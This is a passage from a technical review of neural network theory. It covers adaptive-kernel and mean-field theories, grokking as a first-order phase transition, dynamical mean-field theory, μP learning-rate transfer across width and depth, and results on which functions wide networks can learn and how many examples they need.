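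The infinite-width kernel does not reflect the shared filters, so it needs about as many examples as there are input dimensions. The self-consistent theory predicts that a finite network needs only about √(Nd) examples.

With 62 and 200 training examples, first-order perturbation theory matched the trained networks down to about 24 channels and diverged rapidly below that. The full self-consistent theory did better with few channels, and its accuracy improved as the training set grew. A self-consistent version that kept only the fourth cumulant did not diverge, but it was also inaccurate below about 25 channels. Accuracy with few channels therefore depended on knowing all the cumulants, which theorists can calculate for this model but not for most networks.

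Naveh and Ringel also asked when the teacher's filter becomes visible in a single trained network. They computed the covariance matrix of the trained filters. With many channels, its eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix, but with fewer channels, one eigenvalue separated from the rest and its eigenvector overlapped with the teacher's filter. The predicted boundary was 473 channels in one setting, very close to the measured value. The covariance averaged over many trained networks contains a trace of the teacher at any finite number of channels, but above the boundary the random variation within a single network hides it.

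With almost no noise, a network with quadratic activations is known to learn a single quadratic neuron from about 2d examples, while the corresponding Gaussian process needs on the order of d². Naveh and Ringel also recovered the 2d threshold by solving their equations numerically.

There is much less evidence from realistic networks. A five-layer convolutional network trained on 16, 32 or 64 images from CIFAR-10 showed no measurable departure from Gaussian fluctuations in its outputs, even where its predictions already differed from the infinite-width theory. This supports an assumption behind the method but does not test the method's predictions.

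Ringel and colleagues solved the patch model with the adaptive-kernel equations. Let χ be the factor by which the variance of the output weights is below its standard value, so that χ = 1 is standard scaling and χ = N is mean-field scaling. For a teacher of unit size that the network learns well, the variance of the filters along the teacher's direction grows by a factor Q that obeys the equation from the start of this section:

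Q² − Q − s = 0, with s = χd/N

In the smallest experiment, d = 500, N = 1,000 and χ = 100, which gives s = 50 and Q ≈ 7.6. The number of examples needed falls by about the same factor. This number scales as d^(3/4) when the number of patches, the patch size and the number of channels all grow in proportion. The trained networks followed this scaling, whereas the Gaussian process predicts a number proportional to d. Under full mean-field scaling, with as many patches as numbers in each patch, the number of examples needed would be only about √d.

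Adaptation reduces the number of training examples needed because the filters are shared. Each filter is applied to every patch of every example, so even a small training set provides many patches from which to find one direction. In a fully connected linear network, the whole input is a single patch, so adaptation does not reduce the number of examples needed.

### Grokking as a phase transition

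So far, the neurons have adapted gradually as the data or the labels grew, but they can also change abruptly. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, but its test accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly. Researchers first reported it in language-model architectures learning simple arithmetic.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied grokking with the adaptive-kernel equations under mean-field scaling. They examined networks at the end of Langevin training, varying the noise, the width or the number of examples instead of the training time. They also replaced the single Gaussian for each neuron with a mixture of Gaussians.

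Their first model is an erf network learning the target z + ε(z³ − 3z), where z = w*·x, w* has length 1 and ε = −0.3. For a neuron with weights w, the important quantity is the overlap Φ = w·w*. Its action is

S(Φ) = d { Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) g (b − 2cg)² }, with g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²)

Here b and c are the remaining errors in the linear and cubic parts of the target, and σ_w²/d is the prior variance of each input weight. The interaction strength is u = P²σ_a²/(T²dN), where σ_a²/N is the variance of the output weights and T is now the full noise variance. More data or less noise increases u.

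Because d multiplies the whole action, almost all neurons are close to its lowest minima. When u is small, the lowest minimum is at Φ = 0, and neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. The kernel still adapts there, as in the Gaussian approximation. The cubic error has little effect on a neuron with small Φ, but the effect grows quickly with Φ. At u ≈ 30.2, two more minima near Φ = ±1 become as low as the one at zero. A neuron near either of these points along the teacher's direction and helps to fit the cubic part.

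In physics this is a first-order transition, in which the system changes between two separate states. Self-consistency prevents the neurons from all switching at once. If too many aligned with the teacher, the error would fall, and reducing it further would no longer outweigh the prior's penalty on alignment. If too few did, the error would stay large enough to make more neurons align. Over a range of u, the three minima therefore stay equally deep while the share of aligned neurons rises. Rubin and colleagues compare this to the mixed phase of water and vapour. With still more data or less noise, nearly all neurons align.

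They tested the prediction on 200 trained networks at each of several sizes, starting from N = 700, P = 3,000 and d = 150. As the networks grew, an increasingly sharp transition appeared at a noise variance of about 0.18, which corresponds to the predicted u ≈ 30.2. Before the transition, the measured distribution of Φ also approached the predicted one as the networks grew.

The infinite-width Gaussian process would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, over a hundred times more than these networks had. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the network needs a number of examples proportional to d, compared with d³ for the Gaussian process. They have not proved this, because their derivation controls the ratio P/T but not P itself. The formula for S(Φ) holds only up to the transition and slightly beyond it. After that, the aligned neurons introduce new kinds of error that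 the formula leaves out.

### Modular addition

The second model learns addition modulo a prime number p, in which sums wrap around after p − 1. Each input encodes two numbers n and m by setting two of its 2p entries to 1. The network has quadratic neurons and p outputs, one for each possible answer. The calculation uses the entire addition table as training data.

The untrained infinite-width kernel gives the same eigenvalue to (p − 1)² different functions, so it needs on the order of p² examples to learn this task, which is essentially the whole table. Learning the rule from part of the table requires a different kernel.

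The symmetry of the task simplifies the theory. Shifting or multiplying the inputs modulo p only rearranges the table, so waves of different frequencies separate, and the average error is always a single number a times the target. For each frequency, let Φ be the squared strength of that wave in a neuron's weights for n, and suppose its strength in the weights for m is the same. The action is then

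S(Φ) = p [Φ − u a² Φ² + (γ/3) Φ³], with u = 2σ_a²p²/(NT²)

The linear term is the prior's penalty on larger weights, and the quadratic term is the benefit of reducing the error. The cubic term comes from an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues added to keep Φ finite. They chose its form to keep the frequencies separate, but a more natural penalty gave similar results in an approximate calculation.

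With p = 401 and N = 1,000, a second minimum became as low as the one at Φ = 0 when the noise variance fell to about 0.227. The two stayed level down to 0.175, and below that the second was lower. Between these two variances, the remaining error |a| fell from 1 to about 0.7. This fall follows from self-consistency. The minima are level only at one value of ua², and u is proportional to 1/T², so |a| has to decrease roughly in proportion to T.

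Rubin and colleagues calculated this transition but did not train networks to test it. They compared their result with earlier experiments by Gromov, in which the trained networks' weights were cosine waves. The neurons at the second minimum have the same form, so the theory explains which solution the network finds, but the comparison does not check the predicted noise levels.

### What equilibrium leaves out

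An equilibrium theory does not describe the delay in grokking over training time. It compares the depths of the minima, but the time a network takes to move from one to the other depends on the barrier between them. In the modular-addition action, the barrier at the transition is about 10,000 high for the parameters above, so noise would carry a neuron over it with a probability of roughly exp(−10,000). If a real network reaches the second minimum, it must get there another way, for example while the error is still changing early in training.

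The calculations also replace sums over training examples with averages over all inputs. This removes the difference between training and test error, so the calculations cannot reproduce the long period in which a network has memorized its examples without learning the rule. The abrupt change in the features still appears. Simulations with finite training sets showed the same kind of feature learning, along with a gap between training and test error.

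In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved two simpler models trained by gradient descent and derived the probability of grokking and the distribution of grokking times. Grokking is also a phase transition in these models, and they trace it to the locality of the rule the network must learn.

### Estimating how much data features need

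Solving the adaptive equations for each new network is laborious, and often the main question is how the required number of examples grows with problem size. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) proposed a way to estimate this growth with a few lines of algebra.

Their argument starts from the probability that a random network already resembles the target. Call this probability exp(−E). Bayesian learning multiplies the probability of a function by its likelihood and divides by the average likelihood. The likelihood, without its constant prefactor, is at most 1, and its average over random networks is at least exp(−Pk/2T), where k is the mean squared error of an untrained network. The data can therefore raise the probability by a factor of at most exp(Pk/2T). For a trained network to resemble the target with reasonable probability, we need

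P ≥ 2TE/k

Computing E exactly is hard, so they estimate it for several patterns of feature learning and take the cheapest. For a network with one hidden layer and standard scaling, suppose the target is a cubic function of w*·x and M of the N neurons align with w*. The overlap of a random neuron with w* has variance 1/d, so an overlap of order one costs about d in the action. The M neurons supply a share M/N of the kernel, and producing the target from them costs about N/M in the output weights. Ignoring constant factors, the total is

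E ≈ Md + N/M

E is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd). With N = 10,000 and d = 100, ten aligned neurons give E = 2,000. If the hidden layer did not adapt, E would be about d³, or a million.

If the width grows in proportion to d, so does the required number of examples. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in erf networks, and the number of aligned neurons grew as √(N/d), as predicted. However, they counted a network as having learned once its alignment with the target exceeded 0.1, where 1 is full alignment. The derivation assumes a value close to 1, so the test measures when learning begins rather than when it is nearly complete.

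With two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, several patterns compete:

| Pattern | Estimated cost for a cubic target |
|---|---|
| Neither layer adapts | d³ |
| Some second-layer neurons align with w*·x | √(N₂d) |
| Some first-layer neurons align with w*, and all second-layer neurons shift slightly toward the target | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) |

The third pattern is favored over the second if N₁ is below about √(N₂d), which is 1,000 for N₂ = 10,000 and d = 100. Widening the first layer should therefore move the learned feature from the first layer to the second. In the experiments, the number of aligned first-layer neurons at first grew as N₁^(1/3), as predicted. Then second-layer neurons aligned instead, and the first layer approached its random state. A theory that predicts only the test error could miss this change, because both patterns need a number of examples proportional to d when the widths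 grow with d.

The method also applies to attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. For a cubic target, sequences of length ℓ and a fixed number of attention heads, it predicts that the required number of examples grows as √(ℓd³), rather than as ℓd³, the scaling without feature learning. When Rubin and colleagues plotted learning curves from different networks against P/√(ℓd³), they fell onto a single curve.

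These estimates give exponents but not constants, so they cannot predict whether a particular network needs 1,000 examples or 10,000. They also depend on the list of patterns considered. If a network can use an unlisted pattern that requires fewer examples, the estimate will be too high. The rules for how features pass between layers are heuristic and do not yet cover several interacting features.

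The bound on P is useless when T is near zero, because a network can then fit its training examples without resembling the target elsewhere. The same problem can arise under mean-field scaling, which lowers the noise along with the output weights. Rubin and colleagues suggest replacing T with an effective noise of order one, like T_eff in the theory of the infinite-width limit, but they have not shown that this works.

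## Mean-field equations for gradient descent

The Bayesian theory of adaptive kernels describes a network at equilibrium. But the endpoint of plain gradient descent depends on the initial weights and the path taken from them, so a theory of its mean-field limit has to describe how the neurons change throughout training.

### A moving cloud of neurons

Take one hidden layer with output f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x). (Much of the literature calls this a two-layer network, because it counts the output layer.) The output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the values θ = (a, w) are distributed among them. At infinite width the neurons form a continuous cloud with density ρ(θ), and

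f(x) = ∫ a φ(w·x) ρ(θ) dθ

For the squared error ½E[(y − f(x))²] and a learning rate proportional to N, a neuron at θ moves with velocity −∇Ψ(θ), where

Ψ(θ) = −E[(y − f(x)) a φ(w·x)]

and the average runs over the data. Neurons therefore drift toward values at which their own contribution correlates with the remaining error. The density obeys

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

The same equation describes a fluid that conserves mass, because neurons move continuously and none appear or vanish. The equation is nonlinear since Ψ depends on f, which depends on ρ.

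The network of linear neurons with the single input x = 1 has a simple solution. The cloud of neurons starts as a round Gaussian in the (a, w) plane, then stretches along the line a = w and shrinks perpendicular to it. For the label y = 1, the cloud at the end of training is 1.55 times as long and 0.64 times as wide as at the start. The NTK, here the average of a² + w², rises from 2 to 2√(1 + y²) ≈ 2.83. With standard scaling and a width of 100, it rose only to 2.01.

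The hidden kernel, the average of w², rises from 1 to √(1 + y²). For y² = 2 this is 1.73, whereas the Bayesian theory gave 2. Gradient descent keeps a² − w² fixed for every neuron, so the result depends on the starting weights. Noisy training eventually erases this dependence.

### What is proved about the flow

Four groups derived this limit independently in 2018. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that the neurons of a network trained by stochastic gradient descent converge to the flow as the width and the number of steps grow together. The neurons in any fixed set also become independent of one another in the limit. Their proof requires a smooth, bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. On MNIST, the histograms of trained output weights were nearly identical at widths of 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000.

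*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) gives an explicit bound on the error of the mean-field approximation for training that uses each example once. For small enough steps, the error is at most about √(D/N), where D is the number of weights per neuron, times a factor that grows exponentially with training time. The bound is therefore useful only when the flow reaches a good solution quickly.

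Gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum, even though the error is a convex function of ρ, because f is linear in ρ, and so has no local minima above the global one. Gradient descent cannot take the direct route from one density to another if that requires neurons to vanish in one place and appear elsewhere. A neuron stays where the slope of Ψ is zero, even if Ψ is lower somewhere else. Mei and colleagues constructed a failure of this kind with 800 neurons and an activation that first falls and then rises, trained to tell apart two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different spreads. Training ended with a small or a large error depending on the size of the starting weights, and the flow equation predicted both outcomes.

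Adding Gaussian noise at every step removes the trap. Mei and colleagues proved that, with this noise and weight decay, the flow has a single equilibrium, with density proportional to exp(−βΨ), where β is the inverse noise level and Ψ now includes the weight decay. Since Ψ depends on the density, this equation is self-consistent, like the one in the Bayesian theory. If the noise is weak enough, the network comes close to the lowest regularized error in a time that does not depend on its width but can grow exponentially with D.

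Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that, for training without noise, if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The starting cloud of neurons must cover every direction in which a neuron can point, so that some neurons are always available wherever more of them would reduce the error. Under some technical conditions, the theorem covers sigmoid activations and a modified form of ReLU network. It does not give a convergence rate or a sufficient width, and Chizat and Bach could not rule out a flow that never converges. In a two-dimensional experiment with labels from a four-neuron ReLU network, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

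A finite network deviates from the flow by about 1/√N. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, argued that under certain conditions this deviation shrinks to order 1/N late in training, because gradient descent also corrects the errors from random initialization. With stochastic gradients, reaching that accuracy takes batches of about N² examples. Their derivation is formal rather than fully rigorous, but the errors scaled as predicted in tests with up to 25 input dimensions.

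Solving the flow equation is hard unless the data have a strong symmetry. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) uses a much cruder description, with one variable for each relevant input direction and one for each term of the target. For a linear target, two variables were enough to predict the loss curve. The equations do not follow from the neuron flow and treat all neurons as interchangeable, but they roughly matched the plateaus and drops in the loss of real networks on simple polynomial targets. They were less accurate on targets where the specialization of individual neurons matters.

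### Dynamical mean-field theory for deep networks

With several hidden layers, a neuron no longer has a short list of weights of its own, since it connects to N neurons below and N above. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended the law of large numbers to this case, but the limit depends on whole paths of weights from input to output. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) described training through correlations between neurons' signals instead of through weights, a method physicists call dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT).

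The networks have the output f = (1/(γ₀N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ), where hᵢ are the preactivations of the last hidden layer. The richness γ₀ controls how much the hidden layers change during training. Setting γ₀ = 1 gives mean-field scaling, and in the limit γ₀ → 0 the kernel stays constant during training.

The order parameters, for each layer l and each pair of examples μ and α, are:

- the feature kernel Φˡ(t, s), the average over neurons of the activation on μ at time t times the activation on α at time s;
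- the gradient kernel Gˡ(t, s), the same average for g, the rescaled derivative of the output with respect to a neuron's preactivation;
- two response functions, Aˡ(t, s) and Bˡ(t, s), which measure how the activations at one time depend on earlier backward signals, and how the gradients depend on earlier forward signals.

Two times appear because the weights at time t include every earlier update. The update at time s is a product of activations and gradients at time s. When the weights at time t multiply the activations at time t, the update from time s contributes in proportion to Φ(t, s), the overlap between the activations at the two times.

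The initial weights are Gaussian, so Bordelon and Pehlevan could average over them exactly. The result is an integral over the order parameters with an exponent proportional to N, and at large N its saddle point dominates. There, every neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from one random process:

hˡ_μ(t) = uˡ_μ(t) + γ₀ Σ_α ∫₀ᵗ [Aˡ⁻¹_μα(t, s) + Δ_α(s) Φˡ⁻¹_μα(t, s)] gˡ_α(s) ds

Here Δ_α is the error on example α, and u, which comes from the initial weights, is a Gaussian process with covariance Φˡ⁻¹. The Φ term comes from the accumulated updates. The A term appears because the forward and backward passes use the same initial weights, so their signals are not independent. A similar equation gives the gradients. If γ₀ = 0, only u remains, and the neurons are Gaussian as in the fixed-kernel limit.

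Each neuron's history depends on the kernels, and the kernels are averages over neurons. A computer can solve for both in a loop:

1. Guess all the kernels and response functions.
2. Compute the NTK, which is the sum over layers of Gˡ⁺¹(t, t) Φˡ(t, t), and use it to calculate the outputs and errors over the whole of training.
3. For each layer, draw many Gaussian histories with the guessed covariances and solve the neuron equations for each one.
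4. Average over these sampled neurons to get new kernels and response functions.
5. Mix the new values with the old ones and repeat from step 2.

For a network with three hidden layers, the loop usually converged in about 15 rounds.

### Cost and tests

With P examples and a grid of τ time steps, the kernels are matrices with Pτ rows and columns, so memory grows as P²τ² and computing time as P³τ³. For 10 examples and 100 steps, the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each would have a trillion entries. Solving the theory takes less computation than training a network only if the width is much larger than Pτ. Ringel and colleagues warn more generally that the equations of a theory can take more computation to solve than the network takes to train.

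The direct tests are therefore small. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons each on 10 images from CIFAR-10. The theory matched the loss curves, the final distribution of preactivations and the kernels at all pairs of times. The agreement was nearly perfect even at a width of about 500.

They also compared the full theory with three simpler approximations in a linear network with five hidden layers, trained on 100 examples with γ₀ = 1. A fixed kernel, a first-order expansion in γ₀² and a version without the response functions all gave the wrong loss curve. The first-order expansion fails for deep networks in the rich regime because the relative change in the NTK is of order γ₀²L. Standard scaling corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√N, which gives the familiar ratio L/N.

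For more realistic training, only one consequence of the theory could be checked, that networks of different widths behave alike at the same γ₀. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, had nearly the same loss curves. In a deeper version, the kernels of the later layers differed more between the two widths.

### Differences between random seeds

Two finite networks with different random starting weights give different predictions. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates this variation by expanding the same action to second order around its saddle point. The order parameters then have Gaussian fluctuations with covariance Σ/N, where Σ is the inverse of the action's curvature. This expansion allows γ₀ to be large because it starts from a network that already learns features, whereas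 earlier expansions in 1/N, including the NTK hierarchy, started from one whose features stay fixed.

In the linear-neuron network with one input, the initial NTK has mean 2 and variance 4/N across seeds. This variance stays the same if the kernel is fixed during training. Under mean-field scaling, Θ²/4 − f² stays constant in each network, so the final variance is 4/[N(1 + y²)] to first order. With N = 100 and y = 1, the kernel's standard deviation across seeds falls from 10% of its mean to 5% during training.

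Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in 1,000 tanh networks of width 256, each with one hidden layer and one training example. The variance of the NTK rose briefly and then fell. Predictions on a test input still differed between seeds at the end of training, but less in the richer networks, which agreed well with the theory. Large learning rates, which make the kernel oscillate instead of settling, did not increase the variance.

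In deeper linear networks, each layer adds variance, and strong feature learning can raise the peak variation in the training error. But feature learning reduces the kernels' variance relative to their squared mean.

The number of examples limits this expansion too. In a linear network with P uncorrelated inputs, only one direction in the space of outputs carries the label signal, but random errors enter along all P. The variance of the training error is therefore of order P/N, and the first-order formula fails once P is comparable to N. The calculation is also impractical in general because the curvature has about P⁴τ⁴ entries, or a trillion for 10 examples and 100 steps.

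On the full CIFAR-10 task, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths. Averaging the eight outputs removes most of the random variation, but the averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly than the averaged wide ones, so finite width changes the typical network as well as the spread around it. The slowdown was proportional to 1/N for wide networks, but higher-order terms mattered below about 100 channels.

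### Transferring learning rates

The main practical result of this work is that engineers can find the best learning rate for a wide network by tuning a narrow one, without solving any of these equations. If training approaches a limit as the width grows, the best learning rate should too. This works only if widening the network does not change how fast each layer learns. Yang and Hu (2021) worked out the scaling that ensures this, the maximal-update parametrization (μP). Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that its infinite-width limit is the same as that of their theory with γ₀ = 1.

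The rule follows from the size of a hidden preactivation, which is a sum of N activations multiplied by weights. The initial weights are random and of size 1/√N, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum is of order one. Updates to the weights are correlated with the activations, so their contributions add without cancelling, and each weight should change by only about 1/N to keep the sum of order one.

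Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate for hidden weights should therefore fall as 1/N with width N, so a rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192. The rate for input weights stays constant because the number of inputs does not change. The output weights start at about 1/N or smaller, and their learning rate also falls as 1/N.

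Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*. They tuned a transformer with 40 million parameters and used the same hyperparameters to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

Hayou (2025) proved that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant under μP, but only for deep linear networks. Ringel and colleagues point out that such recipes come from the start of training yet appear to work throughout. Kosson and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*. They found that in language-model training, updates line up with activations in the way μP assumes only briefly at the start. After that, weight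 decay keeps the pace of learning similar across widths. A modified warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start, could largely replace the μP rule. So successful learning-rate transfer is weak evidence that the infinite-width equations describe the rest of training.

### Agreement across widths and depths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* by comparing the trained networks themselves. On millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, wide networks had the same loss curves and gave nearly the same predictions on individual images throughout training. On ImageNet and language modelling, they agreed early in training but diverged later. An average over several narrow networks did worse than a single wide one, so random variation explains only part of the gap.

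Changing the depth requires a further rule. In residual networks, which include transformers, each block adds its output to the signal. Multiplying each output by 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks, keeps the sum of L random outputs at order one. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023) combined this factor with μP and found that learning rates transferred across both width and depth in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They also used dynamical mean-field theory to describe the joint limit of infinite width and depth.

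Changes learned in different blocks add up without cancelling, so with the factor 1/√L each block can change by only about 1/√L. In a very deep network, each block's response to its own weight changes then becomes nearly linear. A factor of 1/L lets every block change by order one. Dey and colleagues (2025) tested this factor on language-model transformers in *Don't Be Lazy: CompleteP Enables Compute-Efficient Deep Transformers*. Learning rates transferred across depth, and training needed 12% to 34% less compute than with the best earlier scaling.

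## What these theories miss, and whether they can help interpretability

Learning rates transfer from narrow networks to wide ones if training approaches a limit as the width grows. We can't infer from this which functions a network can learn in that limit, or how many examples it needs. The answers differ greatly between standard scaling and mean-field scaling.

### Functions built in steps

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

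h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three of the d inputs, and the network has to learn which three. The second function is a staircase because each term is the previous term multiplied by one more input.

A method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. Given P training inputs, kernel regression can only produce combinations of the P functions K(x_μ, x), whatever the labels are. There are about d³/6 products of three input coordinates, and they are uncorrelated, so when P is much smaller than d³/6, these combinations can capture only a small part of the average product. With d = 100 there are 161,700 products, and kernel regression on 10,000 examples can capture at most about 6% of a product, averaged over all triples. The bound holds for every fixed kernel, including the NTK, so a different architecture would not help.

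Gradient descent with mean-field scaling learns h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d. Suppose the hidden weights start at zero and the output weights stay fixed for now. A neuron's weight on input i then changes at a rate proportional to the average of

(remaining error) × φ̇(w·x) × xᵢ

At the start φ̇ is constant, and z₁ is the only input that correlates with the target, so only w₁ grows, in proportion to time t. Once w₁ is nonzero, the slope φ̇ depends on z₁. The term z₁z₂, multiplied by z₁ and by z₂, then has a nonzero average, so w₂ grows like t². Once w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero, w₃ grows like t⁴, so the network finds the relevant inputs one at a time. For h₁ all of these averages are zero at the start, so the weights never move.

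Abbe and colleagues proved that this pattern is general for a fixed function of a few unknown inputs. A network with one hidden layer can learn such a function from order d examples only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The condition is also sufficient, except for some functions with special symmetries. If the staircase gets longer slowly enough as d grows, the number of examples gradient descent needs still grows only as a fixed power of d, whereas the number a fixed kernel needs grows faster than any power.

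Functions like h₁ are harder to learn, but still feasible. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) rates a function by its leap, the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. According to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024), the 2023 paper conjectures that a function with a leap of k ≥ 2 takes about d^(k−1) examples to learn if training uses each example once. For h₁ that would be about d², still far below the d³ that a fixed kernel needs.

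### Can corrections repair the kernel?

Perturbation theory lets the kernel move a little, so it might seem to remove this weakness. Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, argue that it does not, and that corrections work only where the Gaussian process already performs well. (They are Vaintrob and Greenspan, of the research organization Principles of Intelligence.)

The size of the required kernel change supports them. To learn the cubic term of h₂ from about d examples instead of d³, the kernel's eigenvalue for that term has to grow by a factor of about d², or 10,000 for d = 100. In the linear networks of the earlier sections, the power series stopped converging when the scale factor Q had grown by only about a fifth. In deep linear networks, a first-order change in the kernel can also leave the test error no better than that of a network with frozen hidden layers.

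This is a good reason for doubt but not a proof, because the counting argument applies only to predictions that are linear in the labels, and the first-order correction contains a cubic term. Dmitry and Lauren also say the amount of data the kernel needs is exponential, which is a stronger claim than the results of Abbe and colleagues for staircases.

Corrections can help on easier tasks. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier essay by the same two authors, mentions experiments on MNIST by Berman and colleagues in which a corrected theory made much better predictions than the plain kernel limit. The essay warns that the improvement is unlikely to carry over to tasks that require feature learning.

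### What the mean-field limit can learn

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, settled the question for Bayesian learning, at a coarse resolution. The inputs are again lists of d numbers equal to ±1, the target takes values between −1 and 1, and the number of layers is fixed. Call a quantity polynomial if it is at most some fixed power of d. They proved that the following statements are equivalent, up to small changes in the accuracy required:

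- An infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.

So infinite width does not increase or reduce a network's ability to learn. For d = 100, there are about 17 trillion products of ten inputs. By the counting argument, a fixed kernel needs a comparable number of examples to learn such a product, whereas a network needs only about ten hidden neurons to compute it.

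The proof works through a quantity called the reduced entropy. Let p be the probability that an untrained network of width N happens to match the target to within a mean squared error ε. The reduced entropy is

s = −(1/N) ln p

for large N, which is the cost per neuron of matching the target by chance. Vaintrob and Hänni showed that each of the three statements holds exactly when s is polynomial.

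One half of the argument shows that a target computed by a small network has a low negative log-probability under random weights. Take a small network with W neurons in each layer that computes the target, and build one of width N by copying each neuron N/W times and rescaling the weights. A random wide network behaves like this one if, for each neuron, at most d + W + 1 numbers are close to the right values. The neuron's other weight combinations can stay random, because their effects cancel across identical copies. If an accuracy of 0.01 is enough, and d = 20 and W = 10, the negative log-probability is about 31 × ln 100 ≈ 143 per neuron, plus an amount that depends on the size of the weights. The total is proportional to N, like the contribution of the training data under mean-field scaling, so the balance between them does not depend on the width.

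The other half goes from an infinite network to a small one by sampling a limited number of its neurons. The neurons' distribution has adapted to the data, and in principle it could have adapted slightly in too many directions for a small sample to reproduce. Vaintrob and Hänni rule this out with the kernel's eigenvalues. Because the activation is bounded by 1, the eigenvalues in each layer add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can exceed 0.01. The sampled neurons keep what they have learned in these few active directions, and fresh random noise replaces their actual values in all the others, which hardly changes the output.

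The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on all 2ᵈ possible inputs. This limits the number of examples needed. A network with polynomially many weights can represent only a limited variety of functions, so if it fits enough examples, it almost certainly does well on new inputs too.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the Bayesian posterior but not a procedure for reaching it. For example, a small network can compute products of many inputs, so Bayesian learning needs only polynomially many examples to learn them. Yet no algorithm that accesses the data only through averages of limited precision can learn them efficiently, and Abbe and colleagues expect gradient descent to share some of this difficulty. Similarly, in the theory of networks learning from a random teacher, the best solution existed but samplers did not find it.

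The activation must be bounded, which excludes ReLU, although a ReLU that levels off at a high value would qualify. Vaintrob and Hänni also rely on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit, and leave widths between polynomial and infinite to a companion paper.

Depth is the most serious restriction. The exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer can amplify the errors of the one before. If each layer amplified them by a factor of 100, for example, ten layers would amplify them by 10²⁰. Sampling errors fall only as one over the square root of the number of neurons, so the width needed for the guarantee would be 10⁴⁰ times larger. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that their constants are practical. They also decline to state the result as a theorem about circuits, because their construction preserves a network's rough size but not its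 depth.

### Finite networks against their kernels

In the 2017 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, the best Gaussian processes often outperformed neural networks, so the results did not show how weak a fixed kernel can be. Dmitry and Lauren attribute the success on MNIST to the task, which some combination of clustering and linear regression can solve. Convolutional networks, by contrast, outperformed their corresponding Gaussian processes.

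Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single finite network can behave like either limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduced the experiment in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). A network of 200 ReLU neurons was trained to match a teacher network with three. Its output was (α/200) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), so α = 1 is mean-field scaling and α ≈ 14 is standard scaling. At α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. At α = 30, they barely moved, though the loss still fell.

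Simon and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that kernel theories often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite evidence that a language model stays close to the linear behaviour of a fixed kernel during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. A kernel may therefore describe small adjustments to a network that already has useful features, even though it can't explain how the network acquired them.

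### Where averaging over neurons breaks down

Mean-field equations average over neurons, which is accurate only if many neurons represent each feature. In one estimate from *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, only ten of 10,000 neurons aligned with the target. If neurons align independently, that number varies by about three from one network to the next, so the strength of the feature varies by about 30%. If a single neuron represents the feature, we can learn little about any particular network from the average.

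A mean-field density can describe specialization when neurons specialize in groups, as in the experiment with three teacher neurons, where each teacher direction attracted a group of the 200 neurons. Barbier and colleagues needed extra order parameters for narrower networks, in which single neurons specialize.

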